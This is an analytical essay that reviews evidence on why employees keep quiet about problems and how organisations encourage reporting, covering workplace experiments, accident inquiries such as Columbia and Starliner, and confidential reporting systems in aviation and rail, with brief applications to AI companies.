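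A company can learn more from the same answers if the system records "yes" for a fixed number of workers instead of deciding separately for each one. In a group of 100 workers, 7.7% of whom report sexual harassment, recording "yes" for exactly 20 workers chosen in advance, whatever they say, cuts the typical error in the estimated rate from about 5 percentage points to about 1.3. The economists used a similar method, selecting two of every ten workers on a list ordered by team. But a fixed number protects workers less if the answers leak. A supervisor who sees five "yes" answers in a team of ten, and knows that the system recorded two of them automatically, knows that at least three workers complained.

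This extra precision let the economists estimate how harassment was spread across 112 production teams. In 72% of the teams, at least one worker reported threats. The figure was 40% for sexual harassment and 25% for physical harassment. Dismissing a few bad supervisors would not have solved the problem, then. In a newer summary of the study, González Torres and colleagues write that "most managers partake".

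They also conclude that victims are often isolated. When one worker in a team reported sexual harassment, the chance that a second did was only 8%, so a company that waited for two accusers before acting would miss most cases. But these estimates come from surveying about seven workers per team, and the average team had 53. If 7.7% of a team that size would report sexual harassment, that is about four people. Victims may be less isolated than the sample suggests, although a company would have to survey nearly everyone to find the others.

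The trial did not test what happens when managers act on such reports. Senior managers received only overall results, and no supervisor was investigated because of an answer. González Torres and colleagues suggest mild responses to garbled complaints, such as a training course or a closer annual review, because it would be unfair to dismiss a supervisor over a complaint that the garbling may have created. Mild responses also give a malicious worker less to gain.

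The chief executive of an AI company could use the method to find out how many staff have felt pressure to play down a test result, but not what the result was.

### More meetings with the manager

Many companies try to encourage openness by building psychological safety, a group's shared belief that nobody will punish or mock a member for speaking up. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, tested a cheap way to build it at the drug maker Sandoz, then part of Novartis. They randomly split about 1,000 teams into three groups, covering some 7,000 employees in more than 65 countries.

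For six weeks in the fall of 2021, managers in two of the groups received emails urging them to meet one-on-one with each team member every week. A one-page guide told managers in the first group to ask about the employee's needs and ambitions. Managers in the second group were told to ask what was getting in the way of the employee's work. The remaining managers were told only that the company was studying meeting habits.

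Teams were scored from 0 to 100 on their members' average agreement with two statements, one about feeling safe sharing feedback with colleagues and one about whether the team values different perspectives. Meetings about personal needs raised this score by 1.8 points from a starting level of about 83, and by 4.4 points in teams that began in the lowest third. Meetings about obstacles at work raised the overall score by 0.8 points, which could be chance, although teams in the middle third gained 3 points. In a 2025 revision, Castro and colleagues add that the program worked particularly well for junior leaders and in teams with more men than women.

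Another company survey included a statement closer to the researcher's problem: "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences." Average agreement started at 74, and the meetings about personal needs changed it by only 0.2 points, though the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 1.6 to a rise of 2.1. So the trial gives no good evidence that the meetings reduced fear, but it doesn't rule out an effect. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety* nevertheless presents the experiment as showing how managers can make employees more comfortable "speaking up and raising concerns".

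The difference between the two results makes sense, because a manager can make conversations within the team more pleasant, but an employee who speaks up in a large company also has to worry about people above that manager. The survey may also have missed some frightened employees, since only about half of the teams had enough responses both before and after the trial to be included in the main analysis.

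### Sincere and assigned dissent

A leader who hears no objections can order someone to make them, as Israel's military intelligence does with a permanent devil's advocate unit. This critic should be safer than someone who objects unasked, because the leader requested the criticism. But listeners may take the criticism less seriously for the same reason.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on dissent by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments that they thought came from other people, but that the experimenters had prepared. Each participant learned that two others also favored a low award, and that a third either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, and others that the experimenter had asked the dissenter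 to play devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for what they already believed, whereas sincere dissent made people more likely to reconsider.

A possible explanation was that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really thought. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore told some participants the advocate's true opinion, which either matched the assigned position or contradicted it. They also judged the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, not just their thoughts. The sincere dissenter did better than any assigned one. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that real disagreement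 stimulates people's own thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

If a leader tries to protect a real dissenter by making her the official dissenter, colleagues may not be able to tell whether she means what she says. They would then have less reason to punish her, but also less reason to change their minds.

The experiments measured how dissent affects listeners, with no boss present and no penalty for disagreeing. They did not test how often sincere dissenters speak up. If everyone is too frightened to object, the leader can only choose between an assigned critic and no critic. An assigned critic may also find a fact, such as a failed test, that matters regardless of who mentions it.

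### When protection makes reports less believable

In the laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, people could lie about their superiors, and the economists knew who was lying. The 600 participants, nearly all of them students in Hamburg, played 30 rounds in groups of four. An employer decided whether to break a rule. Breaking it earned the employer money and harmed a bystander. An employee decided whether to report the employer to a prosecutor, who could pay to investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee.

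In each round, a random half of the employees were so unproductive that the employer would profit from replacing them. In some sessions employees had no protection from dismissal, and in others the employer could not dismiss anyone who sent a report, even a false one.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
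| Unproductive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who made a false report | 14% | 38% |
| Unproductive employees who made a false report | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |

Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported them, compared with 1% of those who did not. The dismissals cost the employers money because the replacements were less productive. Some people evidently retaliate even when it costs them money, and a model that assumes leaders weigh only their own gains would not account for this.

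Protection led to more honest reports, but guilty employers became less likely to be investigated because prosecutors' growing doubts outweighed employees' greater willingness to report. The chance of an investigation fell from about 66% to 60% for a guilty employer with a productive employee, and from about 75% to 64% for one with an unproductive employee. These figures combine the rates of reporting and investigating, and include the occasional investigation without a report. Misconduct did not decline.

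The rules of the game probably exaggerate the problem. Employers wanted to dismiss half of their employees, employees lost nothing by making a false report and gained complete protection, and prosecutors could not tell a careful report from an invented one without investigating. Our researcher could attach her test results, which an engineer could check in an afternoon. The problem is more serious for complaints that nobody can check easily. In another version of the game, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed the report. They made far fewer false reports, and employers broke the rule less often than when every report brought protection.

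### Stakes, observers and time

Losing the job in a round cost a Hamburg student about €2.67, and only if that round was one of the three drawn for payment. The medical students risked an awkward moment. People with a career or a fortune in stock to lose would presumably be more frightened than either group, so the experiments may understate how often subordinates keep quiet. The experiments may also overstate what a friendly manner can achieve, since someone with more to lose needs better evidence that the friendliness will last.

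The superiors were also unusual. The surgeon's manner was part of the experiment, and the managers at Sandoz knew that their company was studying their meetings. The garment manufacturer announced its survey over the factory loudspeakers, which may have made supervisors more careful for a while. Its senior managers had volunteered to learn about harassment in their plants. A chief executive who prefers not to know is unlikely to allow such a trial, so experiments in real companies mostly cover leaders who already want to listen.

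Most of these experiments ended before a leader could break a promise not to punish. The surgical trial lasted one operation and the program at Sandoz six weeks. The economists called the garment workers again after two weeks, too soon to find out who would get the next promotion. Retaliation was possible in the Hamburg game, but participants changed partners after every round, so no employer could build a reputation for keeping promises.

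Even within a Hamburg session of just over two hours, behavior changed as people learned how protection worked. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, false reports by unproductive employees rose from 77% to 90%, and the share of reports that prosecutors investigated fell from 73% to 57%. Stopping the trial after ten rounds would have made the policy look better than it was.

Evidence for Action's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being* describes a longer trial that three of the economists behind the garment survey have since run in Bangladesh. They assigned whole factories at random and surveyed workers by phone at the start, five times over the next 12 months and again at the end. Over a year, workers can see whether colleagues who complained still have their jobs, and the later surveys can record whether workers keep reporting.

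## Surveys and accident inquiries

Interviews and surveys reach people who have worked for the same boss for years, which most experiments do not. Accident inquiries can trace a warning from the engineer who raised it to the manager who made the decision.

### What employees keep from their bosses

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four remembered at least one important problem they had felt unable to raise with a superior. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. The interviewees most often kept quiet about a colleague or boss who was bad at the job (37.5%) and about faults in how the organization worked (35%). One in five had kept quiet about ethics or fairness.

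The table shows what they were afraid would happen if they spoke. Some people gave several reasons.

| Expected result of speaking up | Share of the 40 who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| They would damage a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| Nothing would change | 25% |
| They would lose their job, a promotion or something similar | 22.5% |
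| They would hurt or embarrass someone else | 20% |

The order of the reasons means little, because only three more people gave the top reason than mentioned punishment. But a promise not to punish would have addressed the stated fears of just nine people. One woman at a consulting firm worried less about promotion than about becoming "an outcast in the family".

Milliken and colleagues speculate that a reputation for complaining could damage an employee's career even if no leader decides to punish her. Her coworkers might trust her less and stop sharing information with her. Her work would then suffer, and her poor results would seem to justify leaving her out. A chief executive can't prevent this by promising not to punish complaints, because it depends on what dozens of other people do.

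About a third of those interviewed blamed their own inexperience or low rank. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which Morrison and two other researchers also linked silence to a feeling of powerlessness.

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. If they were right, a whole team may stay silent because its members share the same fear.

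The 85% who had kept quiet came from a sample that does not represent employees in general. All 40 participants were part-time business students at one university, and they volunteered after hearing that the study was about raising problems with superiors. People who had such an experience to describe may have been more likely to volunteer.

#### Unwritten rules

People can also keep quiet without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and three further studies to examine beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. A blog summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five of these beliefs:

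- The boss will take criticism of a procedure personally.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms careers.

These beliefs helped to explain who kept quiet, even after accounting for other known causes of silence. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the study's observation that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". An employee who feels this way may truthfully say on a survey that she isn't afraid of her boss.

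The rule about solid data is especially awkward for the researcher in the launch example, who is only fairly sure of the fault. If she spends ten days checking, the chief executive will hear about it four days before the launch. She may see the delay as good manners or good science. A leader could ask staff to report suspicions by a fixed date, however weak the evidence, which would at least make an early report seem normal.

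### When more recorded errors are good news

Leaders often judge safety by counting reports. In a 1996 study of drug errors at two teaching hospitals, Amy Edmondson expected well-led units to have fewer errors, but found they had more on record. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the study, explains how she came to reinterpret the numbers.

Trained investigators looked for errors in eight units over six months by reading patients' charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days in each unit. They tended to find more errors in units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching highly in a survey, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). Another researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed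 the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. This ranking largely matched the error rates. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse in one of the punitive units said that after a mistake she "was made to feel like a two-year-old".

Edmondson concluded that people in the open units were more willing to report errors. If so, good coaching should correlate mainly with errors that investigators learned about only because someone volunteered them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for those errors and 0.31 for errors that also showed up in the charts. But with only eight units, chance could explain the difference. The most relevant survey question, whether the unit holds mistakes against people, correlated more weakly with error rates, and that correlation could also be due to chance. Edmondson acknowledged that the data could not separate errors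 made from errors detected.

A raw count of reported errors can make the more dangerous of two wards look safer. If staff on one ward make 20 errors a month and report 90% of them, while staff on another make 40 and report 20%, the records will show 18 errors on the first ward and 8 on the second.

A manager can correct for underreporting with an independent check. Suppose staff report 18 errors on a ward where they feel free to speak up and 8 on a ward where they are afraid to. Reviewers then read a sample of charts and find ten errors on each ward. Staff had already reported about nine of the ten on the first ward and about two on the second. Dividing each ward's reported total by the share reported gives estimates of 20 errors (18/0.9) and 40 errors (8/0.2). Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method assumes that staff are as likely to report the errors that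 reviewers find as any others. Errors that leave no trace in a chart are easier to hide, so the estimate for the second ward is probably too low. An AI company could do the same by hiring outside testers to look for faults and checking how many of those its own staff had already reported.

More error reports can also mean more errors. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a systematic review, covers six studies of medication errors, four of which linked better safety attitudes to fewer errors. Most of those four relied on nurses' own accounts of how often errors happened, which fear can also distort. Still, a good unit may well both report more errors and make fewer. Comparing hospitals is harder still. In *Relationships between nurse managers’ work activities, nurses’ job satisfaction, patient satisfaction*, two hospitals had nearly 10 and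 15 times as many medication errors as a third. A gap that wide probably reflects, in part, differences in how the hospitals record errors.

### Two kinds of fear at Nokia

At the end of 2007, half of all smartphones sold in the world were Nokias, and Apple's new iPhone had 5% of the market. By the fall of 2010 Nokia still had no phone to match it, and the company replaced its chief executive. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) conducted 76 interviews with managers, engineers and outside experts to find out what had gone wrong.

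Timo Vuori and Quy Huy found that Nokia's top managers were afraid of competitors and shareholders, while middle managers were mainly afraid of their superiors and of one another. The top managers pressed for quick results without revealing how serious the external threat was. Developers generally found Symbian, the operating system on Nokia's phones, difficult to work with, but middle managers were reluctant to report bad news to their superiors. The top managers therefore thought the company's technology was better than it was, and they neglected long-term development.

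Top executives and middle managers weren't telling each other bad news. A middle manager who didn't know how much the board and top executives feared Apple had less reason to think a software problem was worth an unpleasant meeting. Leaders who want honest reports from subordinates may have to share bad news with them first.

Vuori and Huy chose Nokia because it was an extreme case, and the people they interviewed already knew the company had lost. Fear may have been just as common at companies that did well. Samsung seems to have been the only established phone maker to prosper in these years, and it adopted Google's Android software while Nokia kept its own. If Samsung's middle managers were equally afraid of their bosses, the choice of software would explain the two companies' different results better than fear does.

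The same researchers later studied how Nokia changed between 2007 and 2013. *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018) explains that the board enforced new norms for conversations with top managers, asked for many strategic options instead of one, and pushed managers to look at data that contradicted their instincts. Nokia gave up phones and rebuilt itself around network equipment. The board could hold top managers to its norms because it could dismiss them, a power their subordinates lacked. But the company was in crisis and had changed its leadership, so the new norms may not fully explain the change.

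### The photographs nobody took of Columbia

Foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003, and hit the left wing. NASA analysts saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell whether the wing was damaged. The engineers assessing the strike wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

Formal requests for photographs went through the mission's managers. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the engineers, asked his own engineering manager instead. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard that someone wanted photographs and asked several colleagues, but not Rocha's team, whether there was a firm requirement for them. She found none and stopped the effort. Rocha then wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it. He later told investigators that he had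 not wanted to jump the chain of command.

On January 24 another manager summarized the engineers' analysis for Ham's team and reported that the strike did not endanger the flight. The summary left out most of the engineers' uncertainty. Columbia broke apart on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, concluded that managers had made the engineers prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA's usual rule was that someone must prove it safe. The engineers could not get the photographs they needed for that proof without already having the proof. Members of the team told the board they had expected ridicule from peers and managers if they pressed their concerns. The engineers had used a channel, but it led to the wrong office, and when it failed, the remaining option was to confront a senior manager in person.

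### Dissent that prevailed on Starliner

After Columbia, NASA gave some of its engineers and safety specialists, known as technical authorities, a chain of command separate from that of the program managers. The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested this arrangement in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. The crew recovered four and docked. NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts could go home in the same capsule.

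NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the contract, and Boeing both signaled that they expected the astronauts to return on Starliner. Others at NASA disagreed. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that NASA's investigators later interviewed 66 people, one of whom compared opposing the managers to "pushing a rock uphill". Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes another: "Why bother? He’s driving in one direction and that’s what he wants." The technical authorities used their channel but felt that the program undervalued or ignored them, and more analysis was done only after people outside the program intervened. In August NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

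The channel was slow partly because it was unclear who had the final say. During the flight, NASA did not declare a mishap or a "high visibility close call", though its rules allowed it to. Either declaration would have made its safety office responsible for the investigation. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) reports that the agency's outside safety panel blamed the lack of a declaration for a long period in which nobody knew who was responsible for the risk. Some employees thought, as Columbia's engineers had, that they had to prove the capsule unsafe. Deadlines added pressure, since the program had been within six months of a planned launch for 41 of the 60 months before the flight.

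The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had been much more positive at first. Its *ASAP 2024 Annual Report* (2025) praised a decision process "rooted in a strong safety culture" and said the technical authorities had had an appropriate voice. The panel's members had watched formal reviews and questioned NASA's leaders in separate meetings, while the investigators interviewed everyone from line engineers to senior managers about the arguments between those meetings. Both accounts can be accurate, because NASA did listen to the dissenters in the end, but many of them spent the summer thinking it wouldn't. NASA accepted the investigators' report in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. In June, Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported that NASA and Boeing were still working through the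 issues the investigators had raised.

### Boeing's reporting channels

Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A panel of 24 experts published its report in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews and seven surveys. The panel studied the channels any warning would have to pass through, since it was not investigating a particular accident.

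A Boeing worker who noticed a fault could tell a manager or use one of several reporting systems, including a confidential one called Speak Up. Employees used these systems, but the panel found that employees were confused about which to choose, and some doubted the systems would protect them from retaliation. Some Boeing engineers approve designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, while on Boeing's payroll. Boeing had reorganized their management to make them more independent. The panel concluded that this helped, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough first.

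In January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, the cover over an unused door blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing later said that Speak Up had received over 500% more reports in January and February than in the same months of 2023. The company's factories are unlikely to have become that much worse in a few weeks, so most of the increase probably came from workers who now thought someone would listen, or who took problems more seriously after seeing one on the news. The number of reports does not show whether managers fixed the reported problems.

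### Warnings before October 7

Israel set up a devil's advocate unit in its military intelligence after Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise in 1973. The unit can send dissenting papers directly to senior decision-makers, and ordinary analysts may also dissent in writing. These channels existed on October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

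Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for a similar attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. According to emails obtained by The New York Times, a colonel in the division guarding the Gaza border praised the analysis but called the scenario imaginary, and the analyst wrote back to disagree. Soldiers who watched the border through cameras had also reported unusual activity, and survivors say their superiors dismissed the reports.

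The army's own inquiries, published from February 2025 onward, concluded that its intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and could not carry out an invasion on that scale. Commanders discussed suspicious signs during the night before the attack but found innocent explanations for them.

Fear played a smaller part here than at NASA, since the analyst objected in writing and persisted. In the terms of the launch example, the army discovered the danger and someone reported it, but the leaders did not act. The devil's advocate unit could circulate papers but could not change the official assessment or move troops, and it did not overturn the accepted view of Hamas. Laboratory results on assigned dissent suggest that officers may also discount objections from an office whose job is to object. A leader could give such a unit more influence by requiring commanders to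 state in advance what evidence would change their minds, and to answer in writing when the unit says it has found that evidence.

An army that investigates itself has reasons to blame a shared mistake instead of particular commanders. The emails are better evidence because the people who wrote them did not know what would happen in October.

### Hindsight and missing people

Inquiries start from a known outcome, usually a disaster. Investigators search thousands of messages for the warning that matched it, but the decision-makers had to pick that warning out from many others that came to nothing. If an army receives 200 warnings of an attack and only one proves correct, ignoring that one looks inexcusable afterwards, but acting on all 200 would have meant responding to 199 false alarms.

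The Starliner flight shows how an outcome can affect people's judgment of a decision even when nobody dies. Another thruster failed during the empty capsule's return, and the safety panel wrote that this confirmed that leaving the astronauts behind was wise. But that thruster was in the crew module, and NASA had made its decision because of thrusters in the service module. The decision would have been just as reasonable if every thruster had worked, because NASA couldn't measure the risk and had a safer capsule available.

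Studying only failures also makes it impossible to tell whether silence caused them. Suppose managers dismissed a serious warning in nine of ten projects that ended in disaster. If they did the same in only two of ten similar projects that ended well, dismissing warnings is probably dangerous. If they did it in nine of those ten too, the disasters must have had some other cause.

A fair comparison group would therefore include projects with similar technology, deadlines and risks that ended safely. Researchers would have to search both groups' records equally hard, which seldom happens because investigators don't subpoena emails from successful missions. People who didn't know the outcomes would then judge which warnings had been serious. For Columbia, the obvious comparison is with earlier shuttle flights. Foam came off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable photographs, and researchers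 could check whether engineers had asked for more information on those flights and what answer they got. For October 7, the comparison would be with other warnings of a large attack, including those that proved false. Boeing's survey answers would be more informative if compared with another aircraft maker's answers to the same questions.

Even without such comparisons, an inquiry can establish where a particular warning stopped, especially from documents written before the outcome. Rocha's unsent email shows that he disagreed at the time. His explanation for not sending it is weaker evidence, because he gave it after seven people had died.

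Surveys have the opposite problem, since they include organizations where nothing went wrong but miss many of the people in them. In Edmondson's hospitals, 55% of the staff who received a questionnaire returned it (159 of 289). If 20% of respondents in a survey with that response rate say they are afraid to report mistakes, the true figure could be anywhere from 11%, if nobody else is afraid, to 56%, if everybody else is. Surveying more people at the same response rate would not narrow that range. Surveys of staff at AI companies have the same weakness, and a worried employee there may also suspect that the company can trace her answers.

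Researchers can narrow the range by giving people more protection and seeing whether their answers change, as the garbled survey in Bangladesh did. They can also interview former employees, who have less to lose, although those who left unhappy may exaggerate. A survey of silence is fairest when it compares groups that had the same problems to report. A company could approximate this by planting harmless faults in several teams' products and counting how many each team reports.

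## Confidential reporting systems

Some industries let employees report dangerous mistakes to an outside body that hides their names. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has done this for 50 years. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces it to a crash on December 1, 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

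### How the American aviation system works

Anyone can send in a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The FAA's reason, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by the pilots' association AOPA, is that people would not trust a system run by the agency that enforces the rules. A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude is admitting to a violation for which the FAA can suspend her license.

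FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. The reporter fills in a form on paper or online. Her name and contact details go on a separate part, the identification strip.
2. NASA screens the report. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. Those reports keep their names.
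3. An analyst may contact the reporter for more detail.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and publishes many of the remaining reports in a database.

After NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter, it no longer has the reporter's name and can't disclose it, even if a later administrator wants it. This makes NASA's promise of confidentiality credible. The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA for names, and in 2021 it stated that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

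The FAA may not use a report to penalize anyone unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the same mistake another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine the reporter or suspend her license if she broke the rule inadvertently, has had no violation in the past five years, and can prove with the stamped strip that she sent her report within ten days. She loses this protection if the event involved a crime or an accident, or showed that she was not competent to fly. The waiver covers only the FAA's penalties, not her employer's, and air traffic controllers come under a separate program.

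NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the February reports, and controllers sent 266. NASA issued 36 alerts that month. Since 1976 it has issued about one alert for every 280 reports, so most reports contribute to a pattern rather than lead to a particular repair. NASA credits the system with helping to produce several safety rules, including the 1981 ban on unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented.

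### Denmark's 2001 law

Denmark allows a comparison over time, because people who reported to its aviation authority lost their confidentiality and then got it back. In 1997 a freedom-of-information request forced the authority to reveal what was in its reports. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to a presentation by Christensen (2007). In 2000 the head of the air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why controllers did not report their mistakes, and the following year parliament unanimously changed the law to restore confidentiality.

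SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes new rules under which pilots, controllers and mechanics must report certain events or face a fine. Those who report within 72 hours are safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offense. At Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, only the incident investigators know a reporter's name. They may give it to management if they find gross negligence, substance abuse or a lack of competence, and management can then order retraining.

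The law also makes it risky not to report a mistake. When a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller has immunity only if she has reported it too. She can't be sure the pilot will keep quiet, so she is safest reporting it herself.

GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group, found that Danish controllers' reports of losses of separation roughly tripled in the first year under the law, from 15 to between 40 and 50. In a loss of separation, aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Controllers' total reports rose from 15 to 980, but that comparison is misleading because the law added many kinds of event that they had not reported before. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives an increase of more than 75% in pilots' reports.

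Part of the pilots' increase may be a recovery from the scare of 1997. If their reports had halved and stayed there until the law changed, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only 88% of the 1996 level. Immunity also came with a fine for not reporting, a briefing campaign and electronic forms, and Naviair began telling reporters what it had found. We can't tell from the increase which of these mattered most. The fall after 1997 is better evidence that confidentiality matters, since the main change then was that outsiders could read the reports. The safety researchers Dekker and Laursen describe reports elsewhere dropping sharply or stopping when a court case or similar threat might expose reporters.

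The reports revealed many situations that could have put an aircraft or vehicle on a runway where it did not belong, and the authority and service providers acted on them. The figures above do not show that Danish flying became safer.

### Close calls on American railroads

The US railroad program is more useful for judging results because it has been evaluated against accident records. Four railroads began testing it from 2007 onward. An employee reports a close call to an outside body, now NASA, which removes the names and passes the report to a team of workers, managers and federal inspectors. The team looks for causes and recommends repairs or new procedures, and senior managers decide whether to adopt them. Employees who report close calls are protected from discipline for many mistakes.

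In *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019) followed each railroad for about five years. They were a separate team from the people running the program, but most worked at or with a US Department of Transportation research center that also ran the trials.

| Site | What the evaluators counted | Before | After | Change | Areas outside the program |
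|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments from human error, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | No clear change |
| 2 | Derailments from damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No comparison |
| 3 | Derailments in rail yards, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% (could be chance) | No comparison |
| 4 | All derailments, per year | 22 | 15 | −32% | −40% |

Derailments at Site 4 fell by a third, but they fell even faster in places without the program, so the drop isn't evidence that the program worked. Sites 2 and 3 were not compared with places without the program. At Site 2, the "before" figure also includes seven later months in which nobody reported a damaged switch, so it partly compares busy months with quiet ones. Site 1 has the best evidence, but it began with more than twice the derailment rate of its comparison site and may have had more room to improve. It also had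 another safety program at the time.

The evaluators' interviews at Site 2 make it more plausible that the effect was real. When a train runs through a switch set the wrong way, it damages the switch. Crews used to try to repair the damage themselves without telling anyone, sometimes so badly that the next train derailed. Once they had immunity, they told a manager, who had the switch fixed at once. In such cases, immunity could prevent an accident within hours, before any committee had studied the report.

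Site 4 sent in more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site, but it had the weakest program. Many reporters there apparently wanted the immunity and gave few details. Management had meanwhile introduced harsher discipline, and workers did not help carry out the repairs. Both freight railroads, Sites 1 and 4, later withdrew. Site 1 doubted that a national database would keep its identity secret, and at Site 4 the national unions opposed a plan to require every crew member to report.

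A second evaluation is less encouraging. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found lower accident rates at participating railroads in some cases, but not consistently over time, and could not separate the program's effects from those of other safety work. Only one railroad in the study formally tracked how it had acted on its reports. Reporting fell by 64% in 2020, when the pandemic cut train services, and by 2024 had not returned to its 2018 peak even though more railroads had joined.

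Few railroads have taken part. *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 23 out of nearly 800. The largest freight railroads promised to join in 2023, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at one of them. Employees there doubted that their reports would stay confidential and that they would be protected from discipline. The trial was due to last 12 months, and the railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, so employees had reason to wonder whether they would still be protected after the trial ended.

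### Dissenting under one's own name

Aviation and rail reports mostly concern unintentional mistakes. An employee who thinks her superiors have made a bad decision needs a different kind of channel, and two US government agencies have long had one.

An employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion" against a technical decision. A panel that did not make the decision reviews her argument, a senior manager rules on it in writing, and she can appeal. A diplomat at the State Department can send a message through the Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the Vietnam War. The department's policy planning staff circulates the message to senior officials and prepares a reply. Both agencies forbid retaliation. Staff have typically used each channel only a few times a year.

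The nuclear process can change how an agency handles a problem, but slowly. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the commission, began objecting to how it judged cracks in steam generator tubes. About a decade later an expert advisory committee found merit in some of his concerns, and the commission added them to its work plan. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should not keep running until its owner showed that it met the earthquake conditions of its license. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal.

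The Dissent Channel deals with policy, where it is harder for a panel of experts to settle who is right. In July 2021 diplomats in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse quickly as American troops left. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read and answered their message, but the withdrawal went ahead and Kabul fell in August. In 2017 hundreds of diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's ban on travelers from several mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go.

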